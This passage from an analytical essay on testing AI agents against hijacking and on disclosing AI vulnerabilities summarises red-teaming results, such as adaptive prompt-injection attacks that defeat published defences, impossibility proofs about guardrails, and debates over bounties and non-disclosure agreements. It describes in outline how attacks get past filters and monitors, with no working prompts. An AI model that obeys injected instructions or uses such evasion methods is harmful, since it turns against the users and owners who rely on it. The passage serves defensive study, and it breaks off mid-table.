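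This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, that each has the same chance of success, and that the testers attack as well as real attackers would. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reports results that bear on the first two assumptions. It describes attempts to make an AI agent perform five tasks for an attacker, from sending an innocuous email to downloading and running a malicious script. A single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average. After 25 attempts at each attack, the average success rate rose to 80%.

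If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded on every task. The lower figure suggests that the agent kept resisting some tasks even when the testers repeated the attack. For those tasks, treating attempts as independent would overstate how much an attacker gains by repeating them.

The competition that supplied Dziemian and colleagues' attacks gives a larger sample. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it with support from several AI developers and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. To succeed, participants had to hide instructions in material such as an email or a web page, get the agent to take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, keep any sign of it out of the agent's reply. The success rate ranged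 from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and each model's rate stayed roughly constant as attempts accumulated.

At a 0.5% success rate, 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 39% of the time. But all the successes against Claude Opus 4.5 came in 13 of 37 scenarios. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on that model. If they spread them evenly, each of the other 24 scenarios received about 324 attempts without a success, which is enough to rule out a success rate much above 1% in those scenarios but not to show that they are safe.

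These rates probably overstate how often ordinary attackers would succeed. Dziemian and colleagues point out that participants saw the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, while real attackers often lack this information. But an agent that reads thousands of emails or web pages a day gives attackers many chances, so even a low success rate can matter.

### What happens when attackers adapt

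Testers who reuse a fixed set of attacks learn how well a system resists known attacks. To examine how much this understates the danger, CAISI used AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, Slack and a bank. In each scenario an agent works on a legitimate task and comes across hidden instructions to do something else.

The agents ran on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, which resisted known attacks much better than the previous version. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then held a red-teaming exercise with the UK AI Security Institute. The testers developed new attacks on a random sample of the workspace tasks and measured them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded against the same model 81% of the time.

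The new attacks also worked in the other three simulated environments, which suggests that an attacker may not need to know a target in detail. CAISI ran these tests on one model, which is now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The comparison still shows that an owner who relied on the 11% would have underestimated the danger by a factor of seven.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found even larger gaps. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team used methods that score the response to each attack, keep the most promising attempts and build new ones from them. Against most of the defences, more than 90% of these adapted attacks succeeded.

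Some of the defences add wording that helps the model tell trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Fixed attacks succeeded against this and a similar defence as little as 1% of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% for fixed attacks to 96% for adapted ones. PIGuard, a separate program that looks for injections, did somewhat better, with adapted attacks succeeding 71% of the time.

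The MELON defence runs the model a second time with a harmless request and compares the model's actions in the two runs. Nasr and colleagues' automated attack beat it 76% of the time without information about the defence, and 95% of the time with a description of how it works. Keeping the design secret would therefore have stopped only a small share of the attacks.

People did better than automated attacks in a competition that Nasr and colleagues ran with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants together broke every one, while the automated search broke 69%. A company that hires two testers should not expect the same result, because a group of hundreds has many more ideas to draw on.

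The team deliberately gave its attackers plenty of computing power and chose the method it thought most likely to break each defence. Its figures therefore show that someone can break these defences, but not how much it would cost. The cost matters in practice, because a thief seeking a £40 refund will not spend £4,000 on computing.

An adaptive attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the strength of the defence. In *RAISED* (2026), which describes a way of training agents to resist prompt injection, an automated attacker could not learn in most configurations because it received no useful feedback. The paper does not treat the attacker's failure as evidence that the defence was robust. An owner who buys automated testing could ask for evidence that the attack software works, such as results from first running it on a system with a known weakness.

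The gap is sometimes narrower. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the best fixed attack with the best adapted attack on each of several defences. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adapted ones.

Both models and attackers have improved since then. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, attacks from Gray Swan's competition worked less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. The Google DeepMind team therefore built a stronger attacker. Sixteen AI agents, working in eight pairs, search for a working injection while sharing notes and a ranking of the best attempts so far. In each of 100 simulated scenarios, they try to make another model call a tool unrelated to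 the user's request.

The team changed the attacking model and kept the defending models the same. Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted 150 attempts in 79% of scenarios against the oldest attacker, Gemini 3.6 Flash, but in only 31% against the newest, Gemini 4 Argon. As a defender, Gemini 4 Argon resisted all three older attackers in every scenario. Against an attacker as capable as itself, it resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 attempts and in 66% after the full 320.

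An owner who tested Gemini 4 Argon with one of the older attackers would have seen up to 15,000 attempts without a success. By the sampling calculation, that would rule out a success rate above about 0.02%. A better attacker then broke 13 of the 100 scenarios with the same number of attempts in each. The calculation applies only to attackers like the ones in the test, no matter how many attempts they make.

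These figures probably overstate the danger to a finished product. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the safeguards that Google places around its Gemini models. The actions they asked for were also mostly harmless, which made a model that recognises harmful requests less likely to refuse. In a separate test on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, they left the safeguards on around an older model, Gemini 3.6 Flash. A published attack tool succeeded in two scenarios, and a version of their own attacker succeeded in six within 25 attempts.

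It is less clear how many real attackers adapt like this. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, collected over 32,000 prompt injections from live websites that a browser agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026. Replayed unchanged, the injections worked on only a few percent of tasks. When software rewrote them in response to each failure, they worked 78.79% of the time on average across the agents tested, and 95.41% against the weakest. Many of today's attackers apparently leave the same text for any agent that visits. A fixed test may give a fair idea of that threat, but it won't show what a determined attacker could do to a particular system.

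### What the NIST proof establishes

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical argument against testing an AI system once and considering it secure. According to NIST, a proof by its senior scientist Apostol Vassilev shows that no fixed set of guardrails, the rules and filters that block forbidden requests or answers, can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof appeared in a preprint, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), and the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* published Vassilev's article in May 2026.

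Vassilev adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. The theorem concerns a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. The argument has five steps:

1. A policy bans infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a banned prompt longer by adding harmless words.
2. Choose a number n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n". Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many banned prompts.
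3. Suppose the checker could confirm the statement for one of them. A program could then search through all banned prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
4. This search program needs a fixed amount of code plus enough space to write down n, which takes about log₂ n bits. If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n.
5. A program shorter than n would then output x, although the checker had confirmed that no such program exists. The checker can therefore never confirm the statement, even though it is true of infinitely many prompts.

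Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy. The proof does not fully support that conclusion. The statement the checker cannot confirm is about the length of the programs that could produce a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful, so a filter could block the prompt without confirming the statement. The search in step 3 also has to go through every banned prompt up to a given length, and a program that can identify all those prompts could also block them.

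The argument assumes prompts of any length and unlimited computing power. Vassilev gives a second version for real models, which can take in only a limited amount of text. This version assumes that the system has access to every program that outputs text up to that length. In one of its two cases, the statement the checker fails to confirm is false, so the checker is right to reject it.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a limit that applies more directly to filters. For a model that can output any text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the policy. An algorithm can do this for a list of banned phrases, but none can do it for a ban on all programs that would take a harmful action when run. Every filter for that second policy therefore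 makes infinitely many mistakes.

A filter that makes infinitely many mistakes can still make them very rarely in normal use, and the proof sets no minimum error rate. If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect filter exists in principle, although there is no general method for building one. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) gives another impossibility result for defences that adjust prompts smoothly and leave safe ones unchanged. That result does not cover filters that reject a prompt outright, or human review.

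Check Point overstates Vassilev's proof by presenting it as a mathematical basis for continuous red teaming. An owner could accept that no filter is perfect and still test once a year, because none of these proofs establishes how quickly new weaknesses appear or how many of them a test finds. Vassilev's practical advice is sound, but it comes more from security experience than from the theorem. He recommends constant red teaming, frequent updates to the guardrails, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make finding a new attack require more resources than attackers have.

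### The case for continuous assessment

Attackers can test a public system whenever they like. Anyone can write to the shop's assistant today, try again after the next update, and use an attack program released last week. If the shop tests once a year, outsiders will usually test its changes first. Testing before each release lets the shop check changes before outsiders can, at least for the changes it controls.

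Regular testing can also reuse past attacks. Once a tester has found a way to get an improper refund, the shop can store the attack and replay it after every change, which can reveal when an update has undone a repair. Replays take little effort, so skilled testers have more time to look for new attacks.

Test methods need to be updated as well as tests repeated. In Nasr and colleagues' experiments in 2025, people found weaknesses that automated attacks missed. A year later, human-written attacks hardly worked against the newest Gemini models, while Kurakin and colleagues' automated attacker still succeeded. A testing contract that locked in its methods in 2025 would have relied on the weaker approach by late 2026.

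Some testing is already repeated at short intervals. Gray Swan held its competition six times between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The organisers planned new scenarios and the latest models for each round, so that developers could not just prepare for the previous one. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* supports this approach and describes AI security evaluations as "a continuously moving target". But these competitions mostly test models in simulated settings, so they do not replace tests by a system's owner.

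### What continuous assessment costs

NIST acknowledges that constant testing may be expensive. Kurakin and colleagues' search could use 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios, or 32,000 for each model they tested. A large bank might pay for that after every release, but the shop probably could not.

With a fixed budget, more frequent tests have to be smaller, and smaller tests catch less. Suppose a thorough yearly test catches 90% of the weaknesses present and repairs take 30 days. The average weakness then stays open for about 253 days. Lighter monthly tests shorten that average only if each one catches more than about one in eight of the weaknesses present. If each monthly test costs a twelfth as much as the yearly test and also catches a twelfth as much, the average rises to 415 days.

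A cheap automated check may well catch more than one weakness in eight, because many attacks reuse known methods, but it will catch only the kinds of weakness it looks for. A sensible compromise for a small owner is to run automated checks every month, test each important change before release, and pay skilled testers once a year to look for what the automated checks miss. The owner should also set aside money for repairs, since finding a flaw sooner achieves little if nobody is available to fix it.

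More testing also produces more records that could leak. Twelve reports a year pass through more inboxes than one, and a library of replayable attacks would be valuable to a thief, especially if some of the attacks also work on other companies' systems. But the number of recorded weaknesses that remain unfixed need not rise.

If tests are perfect, each weakness stays open for r days after it enters a report, however long it waited before that. With six weaknesses a year and 30-day repairs, an average of about 0.5 recorded weaknesses are open under either schedule, but the schedule changes how they are grouped. A yearly report would describe about six open weaknesses at once, and most of it would be out of date a month later. Monthly reports would describe one weakness every other month on average. Someone who stole a single report would therefore usually gain less from a monthly one. Someone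 with lasting access to the shop's files would see every weakness under both schedules.

Faster repairs reduce the danger from records as well as from undiscovered flaws. If the shop halves its repair time, the average number of recorded weaknesses still open halves too. The shop can also delete detailed steps it no longer needs, although it needs to keep some for replays.

### Testing the model while missing the system

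Frequent tests can still focus on the wrong part of the system. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming began as a way to question a whole plan, but in AI has become a search for flaws in models. They trace the practice from Prussian war games in the early nineteenth century through Cold War simulations to computer security. They think a red team should ask whether a problem needs AI, how parts of the system might fail together, and who might misuse the system.

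They propose testing at two levels. Model testing looks for inputs that make the model misbehave. System testing follows the product through seven stages, from the original idea to its retirement, and covers suppliers, staff, data and incident response. Findings at one level should shape the tests at the other. For example, if model testers find that the shop's assistant often obeys hidden instructions, system testers should check everything it can do after obeying one.

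Continuous testing could worsen the imbalance, because a program can easily send thousands of prompts to a model every night but cannot easily detect that a former employee still has an account. The experiments above have the same bias, since they all measure what hidden instructions or jailbreaks make a model do.

Majumdar and colleagues recommend monitoring systems for changes in behaviour after release, and write that no amount of testing beforehand can anticipate every problem. They object to narrow testing, not to repeated testing. An owner can widen the scope by putting ordinary checks of accounts, tool permissions and suppliers on the same schedule. Majumdar and colleagues present arguments but no measurements, and they concede that methods from ordinary computer security may not transfer neatly to AI. The McHire and Eurostar cases nonetheless support their main point, since both systems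 had serious flaws outside the model.

### Limiting what the system can reach

An owner may gain more from restricting what an assistant can do than from testing it again. Under the fix suggested for the shop's refund tool, a customer who fools the model still cannot send money to an unknown card. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists such restrictions among the measures that organisations already apply to AI agents, including least privilege (giving a system only the access it needs) and zero trust (checking each request even when it comes from inside the organisation's network).

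Such limits also have a mathematical justification. Amer and colleagues show that a program can exactly enforce a ban on specified actions if it monitors every action and detects each one in time to stop it. The program does not have to judge whether the text behind an action was an attack. The shop can therefore enforce a rule on refunds exactly, even though a filter on customers' messages cannot be exact.

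Early experiments are encouraging. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests of Progent, a defence that controls an agent's tool calls from outside the model. Progent cut the average success rate of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack adapted to Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The test used only one hand-written adaptive attack and three runs per condition, so a more persistent attacker might still have succeeded. Even so, the result contrasts sharply with Nasr and colleagues' experiments, in which most defences failed.

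Researchers who specialise in attacks have reached similar conclusions. Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that restrict what agents can do and keep untrusted text from steering them. Kurakin and colleagues recommend several layers of defence rather than relying on the model's training alone.

Limiting what an assistant can do has its own weaknesses. An assistant with no access to orders is safe but useless, and each permission that makes it useful also gives an attacker a target. Limits also don't prevent harm that requires no forbidden action. For example, the assistant in Bunq's banking app could show a customer a phishing message, which a rule against transfers would not have prevented. Amer and colleagues' result has the same gap, because their exact control covers specified actions but doesn't judge whether a message is harmful.

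Limits also change along with the rest of the system. If a manager raises the refund cap before Christmas, an attacker can take more money even though the model hasn't changed. A developer may add a second way to issue refunds and forget to apply the cap to it. So although limits reduce the damage from weaknesses that testing misses, someone still has to test them.

Those tests take comparatively little work. A refund rule in ordinary code normally gives the same answer to the same request, so a tester can check each case with one attempt, whereas testing a model may take hundreds. The shop can try a refund to a stranger's card, a refund above the cap and a second refund on the same order, and repeat those tests whenever someone changes the rule, the refund service or the permissions behind it.

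## The case for keeping vulnerability details private

Once a tester has found a way to get an improper refund, the shop has to decide who may read the steps. One option is to share them with as few people as possible. In the strictest version, only the owner sees the details. More commonly, a closed group of contracted testers, vendors of the affected products, and sometimes the government also sees them.

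The right version depends mostly on who can repair the flaw. If the shop wrote the refund service itself, it can add the missing check without telling anyone, and sharing the details would add risk without helping. If the flaw is in the rented model, the provider has to know about it, and so do other developers if the same attack works on their models. Under either version, the shop could still tell customers that it had fixed a flaw in its refund system without repeating the messages that exploited it.

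### What secrecy gains

One argument for keeping the details private is that attackers then have to find the weakness themselves. Suppose a thief needs 50 hours of trial and error to find wording that gets the shop's AI system to issue false refunds, and can then take 20 refunds of £40 before the shop notices. That comes to £16 an hour, with a good chance of finding nothing. With the test report, the thief might earn the same £800 in one hour. Every new thief has to repeat the 50 hours of work unless someone posts the report.

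Gene Spafford, a computer scientist who takes some of the blame for spreading the slogan "no security through obscurity", accepts that secrecy gives some protection, because it increases the work an opponent must do. He makes this point on the website of CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that attacks on flaws in ordinary software spread faster and reached more of the target population when the flaws became public in full than when their finders used a more limited form of disclosure.

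Publishing a flaw helps defenders if they can do something about it, but some flaws in AI have no ready fix. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they attacked, so a prompt injection published today may still work after every affected system's owner has heard of it.

Secrecy also buys time, though how much depends on leaks and on rediscovery, the independent finding of the same flaw by someone else. Suppose rediscovery takes 300 days on average and is equally likely on any day. The chance that nobody else has found the flaw after t days is:

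chance of remaining secret = e^(−t/300)

Suppose outsiders take an average of 300 days to find a flaw independently, with the same chance of finding it each day. The chance that it is still secret is then about 90% after 30 days, 30% after a year and 9% after two years. The 300 days is an invented figure, and leaks would shorten it, but the pattern is a problem for the case for secrecy. Flaws with no ready fix seem to need secrecy most, but owners would also have to keep them secret longest. A delay can still help if the owner uses it to restrict what the system can reach.

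Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, concede that hiding how a system works can make its flaws harder to find. They object to relying on secrecy because the flaws remain, and an owner who feels safe may put off fixing them. The shop could answer that secrecy is one of several defenses it uses, but that answer holds only if it is also working on the others.

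### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

The slogan about obscurity contradicts a wartime one, "loose lips sink ships". Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tries to work out when each is right. Peter Swire, a law professor who had advised the Clinton administration on privacy, sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. His four categories might apply to the shop as follows:

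| Swire's category | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source | Low | High | A fault in a free software library whose code anyone can read, and which many other websites need to fix |
| Military | High | Low | The exact messages that trick the refund tool, which only the shop can repair |
| Information Sharing | High | High | A jailbreak that works on several developers' models |
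| Public Domain | Low | Low | The fact that chatbots sometimes obey hidden instructions |

Telling only the system's owner suits the military category, and sharing details within a closed group suits the information-sharing category. In Swire's view, secrecy works best when defenders can reliably recognise one another and someone has the authority to make them act. Disclosure works better when many unconnected users need the fix and nobody can inform the well-intentioned ones alone. The security teams of a few large AI developers can recognise one another, but website owners cannot in the case Landerer and colleagues describe, where thousands of sites had vulnerable chatbot plugins. Anyone who tried to warn all those owners privately would probably warn some attackers too.

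Swire's draft paper *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001) uses a pit covered with leaves to illustrate the value of hiding a defence. A trespasser who doesn't know about the pit may fall in, but one who does will walk round it. Hiding works best when attackers come only once, learn little from the attempt and cannot pass on what they learn. It works badly for firewalls, packaged software and encryption, because attackers can easily try many times and post the results online.

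A public chatbot has the same problem, although its owner can limit the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, blocking an account after five attempts instead of 100 cuts the customer's chance of succeeding from about 39% to 2.5%. Someone with a leaked test report might need only one or two attempts, so the limit protects the shop better while the report stays private. The limit does little against a thief who can open hundreds of accounts.

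Swire treats surveillance as a special case because people can walk past a hidden camera many times without finding it, whereas a trespasser who falls into the pit shows everyone behind where it is. The shop could publish an old flaw and still keep secret which patterns of messages trigger an alarm. This secrecy may help only a little, since Nasr and colleagues usually beat the MELON defence even without knowing how it works.

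The model is hard to apply. In a reply to the security writer Adam Shostack, Swire agreed that it is often difficult to estimate how much attackers learn from an attack. He also granted that there is less reason to withhold the details if attackers can work them out from rough information.

Swire's economic analysis also counts against letting owners decide alone. He expects government agencies and companies with monopoly power to hide more about their security than is good for society. His follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats staying ahead of competitors as a separate motive for secrecy. An owner can present this motive as a security concern, and outsiders who cannot see the details have little chance of telling the difference.

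### Why software's habits may not suit AI

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that AI researchers borrowed their views on openness from software security without checking whether those views suited AI. Their main example is GPT-2, a text-writing model whose larger versions OpenAI held back in 2019 for fear that people would use them to write fake news and reviews. Two students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile. One of them pointed out that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw.

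According to Shevlane and Dafoe, keeping a software flaw private for a month can be reasonable, because developers can often write a complete fix within weeks and send it to users automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems, building by building. Some AI misuse exploits things that are even harder to replace, such as people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which criminals relied on when they imitated a chief executive over the telephone.

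Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same result, because every researcher could use that excuse. They suggest researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

Their subject is research that helps people misuse AI, so the argument applies only partly to flaws in deployed systems. It applies well to a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a biological weapon, because the victims may never have used the model and people who already have the answer would still have it after the jailbreak was fixed. It is a poor fit for the shop's refund tool, since a few lines of ordinary code can block refunds to unknown cards. In *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management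 for AI/ML Systems*, Dempsey and Grotto want to extend software's disclosure policies to AI, partly because too many organisations are unaware that their AI has vulnerabilities. Those policies are probably the better starting point for an owner like the shop.

Shevlane and Dafoe's most useful idea for deciding what to publish is that publication mainly benefits people with enough skill to use the knowledge but not enough to discover it. Almost anyone can paste a working jailbreak into a chat window, but rebuilding one from a description of the general technique takes some skill. Describing the weakness while withholding the prompt therefore stops many potential attackers and still lets other defenders know what to look for.

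### Bounties that require silence

OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders to find universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful questions, but require these testers to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed information about biological threats. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they take part, but they need Anthropic's consent to reveal the test questions, details of the safeguards, or any jailbreak, including those Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic may use, share and publish their submissions indefinitely.

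In 2025 OpenAI invited testers to find a single prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer ten biological and chemical questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened for applications in April 2026, used five biological questions. Both programmes required testers to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that the bounty would become a permanent private programme, doubled the top reward to $50,000 and kept the non-disclosure requirement.

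There are good reasons to keep much of the detail from security testing private. A working jailbreak could help outsiders misuse the system until the developer blocks it, and the answers it produces stay dangerous after the fix. Even the test questions give some idea of what a weapon-maker needs to know.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, agree that nobody should post a powerful jailbreak before a fix, but they object to agreements that keep testers silent indefinitely. In their view, these agreements do more for the companies' reputations than for public safety, because developers like to boast that their models withstood outside testing. The companies also grade the submissions themselves, often against criteria that outsiders cannot see, so the public cannot tell if they play down a serious finding. Barton-Cooper has reported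 jailbreaks to developers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for them, so both know the disclosure system well and would benefit from better terms.

Other vendors may never hear of a flaw that affects them. A universal jailbreak sometimes works on several companies' models, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether the agreements allow a finder to warn the other companies. Even if they do, a warning may go unanswered. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) about a universal jailbreak that had produced guidance on building a chemical weapon, and he received only an automated reply.

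The agreements may also drive testers away. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, questions why anyone would sign an agreement just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when payment is uncertain. Some finders instead post their jailbreaks on social media, which the agreements are supposed to prevent. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for universal jailbreaks that concern biological threats, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave go too far when they write that people outside the bounties have no safe way to report such flaws.

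Anthropic is more open about jailbreaks that could help with hacking. It set up a separate programme for those that affect its Fable 5 model, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can take part without a non-disclosure agreement. Finders may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. The nature of the harm could explain some of it, since a company can patch a server but has no comparable way to protect a population from a new pathogen. That justifies keeping the prompts and answers secret, but not requiring participants to stay silent about the general type of flaw after Anthropic has fixed it.

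Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement. Researchers would still keep full prompts and harmful outputs private, but they could publish a general account once a fix is in place or an agreed period has passed. They could also inform governments and other affected developers at any time.

A recent test of an OpenAI model shows that something similar can work. SecureBio assesses biological risks from AI. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version of the model, with its outer safeguards switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a version that refused every request. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published its summary on 2 December. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the public was probably in little danger while the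 finding was private.

Even a general description of a vulnerability carries some risk. If a tester writes that a filter misses requests split across several messages, a capable attacker knows where to start. The tester and the company therefore have to agree on how much to say, and the company will usually prefer to say less.

### Sharing inside a closed circle

AI developers have a channel for warning one another. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an information-sharing agreement. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three categories of information: vulnerabilities (such as jailbreaks), threats, and capabilities of concern (such as a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks). Its *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which partly answers the worry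 that other vendors never hear about vulnerabilities kept private.

The answer is partial because sharing is voluntary, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, and because few firms take part. The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee that it has six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, the Chinese developer Moonshot and the shop are not members. Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes briefings to government as also voluntary and sometimes informal.

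A contributor to the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* saw an advantage in privacy, because a company's lawyers and press officers may approve sharing information with other developers when they would block its publication. A rule that forced Forum members to publish everything might lead them to share less. The same person noted that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether or how the Forum enforces it.

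Sharing findings only within a small group can also leave members of that group poorly informed. In June 2026 the US government cut off access to Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) traced the concern to Amazon, which had found a way to make the model write demonstrations of software flaws. Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It later reviewed a report that it believed had prompted the order, and said other companies' models could do the same things. Moussouris, who had seen Amazon's findings, said the prompts supported defensive work. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, but the public could not check either side's account without the report.

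### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

How much a company withholds can depend on how much harm the details could do. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so criminals had little to gain from reading about them.

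Later findings were more serious. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and exact discovery dates. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods based on different mathematics.

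This is close to an ideal case for secrecy, because defenders can switch to the post-quantum standards without knowing which older algorithm is weak. Switching takes time, and even Anthropic and OpenAI, which have brought their plans forward by years, expect to finish in the first half of 2027. An attacker with the full method might need much less time. Today's defenders have strong algorithms to switch to, unlike those in a scenario Swire considered in 2001. If mathematicians learned to break RSA, a common encryption method, he expected hiding to become more important because no strong algorithm would be left.

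People outside the two developers and the government also knew some of the details. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, as saying that his company had been briefed but could not yet share all the details. Eight companies, including Cloudflare, Apple and Microsoft, urged organisations to switch as soon as possible.

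Organisations without access to the details have to guess how exposed they are. Prince advised them to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, another common method, could be at risk. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) was more reassuring about one widely used form of RSA. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the National Security Agency wrote of "a significant threat", while a statement it issued with two other agencies on the same day found no immediate and widespread threat. More detail would help a bank with ten old systems and one team of engineers decide which system to replace first.

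Withholding the details did not keep markets calm. Bitcoin's signatures depend on elliptic-curve mathematics, and the companies did not say whether their findings affect it. Bloomingbit reported a sharp fall in bitcoin's price. The reaction to the joint statement itself was less clear. The Rupture Brief recorded a rise from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, which had reversed by mid-afternoon. Other news also moves the price, but investors have a reason to sell if they cannot rule out that the findings affect bitcoin.

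Naming the affected algorithms would help the bank and the investors, but it would also tell attackers where to search. Attackers already know from the warning that a search can succeed. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that laboratories outside America are also doing this research, so their approach depends on organisations switching algorithms before someone else finds the same weaknesses. The two companies have not set a date for publishing the details, even after the switch is complete.

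## The case for publishing details on a deadline

The silence over the cryptographic findings has no end date. Supporters of coordinated disclosure accept a period of silence while the vendor works on a fix, but most want it to end on a date the vendor cannot keep postponing.

### What each side gains

Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, describes coordinated disclosure as an exchange. The finder gives the software's maintainers an insight they lacked and keeps quiet while they prepare a fix. In return, the maintainers answer quickly, investigate, keep the finder informed and give credit. Filippo Valsorda once led the security team for Google's Go programming language and taught new members to treat reports this way.

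Vendors often used to threaten well-meaning finders with legal action. In Valsorda's account, the industry only learned that threats were counterproductive because of the full disclosure movement, whose members published flaws without waiting for a fix. The exchange between finders and vendors therefore depends partly on the finder's freedom to publish, which a tester gives up by signing an indefinite non-disclosure agreement.

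There is also an economic argument for a deadline. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled a vendor that decides when to release a repair and a public-interest body, such as the coordination centre CERT/CC, that decides how long to keep the flaw secret. A quick repair costs the vendor more than a slow one. A slow repair costs users more, because attackers have longer to exploit the flaw. The vendor bears only part of the users' losses, for example when some of them switch to a competitor. In a simplified version of the model, it chooses the repair time t that makes this sum as small as possible:

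vendor's cost = C(t) + λ × L(t, T)

When a vendor bears only part of the losses that a flaw causes users, it typically finishes the repair later than would minimize the combined cost of the repair and those losses. An earlier deadline for publishing the flaw's details increases what users lose if the repair is late, and therefore what the vendor loses too.

As an invented example, suppose a repair that takes t days costs £900,000/t, so a 30-day repair costs £30,000 and a 60-day repair costs £15,000. Users lose £1,000 for each day the flaw is unrepaired but secret, and the vendor bears a quarter of their losses.

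| Situation | Repair finished | Cost of repair | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best result for everyone | Day 30 | £30,000 | £30,000 | £60,000 |
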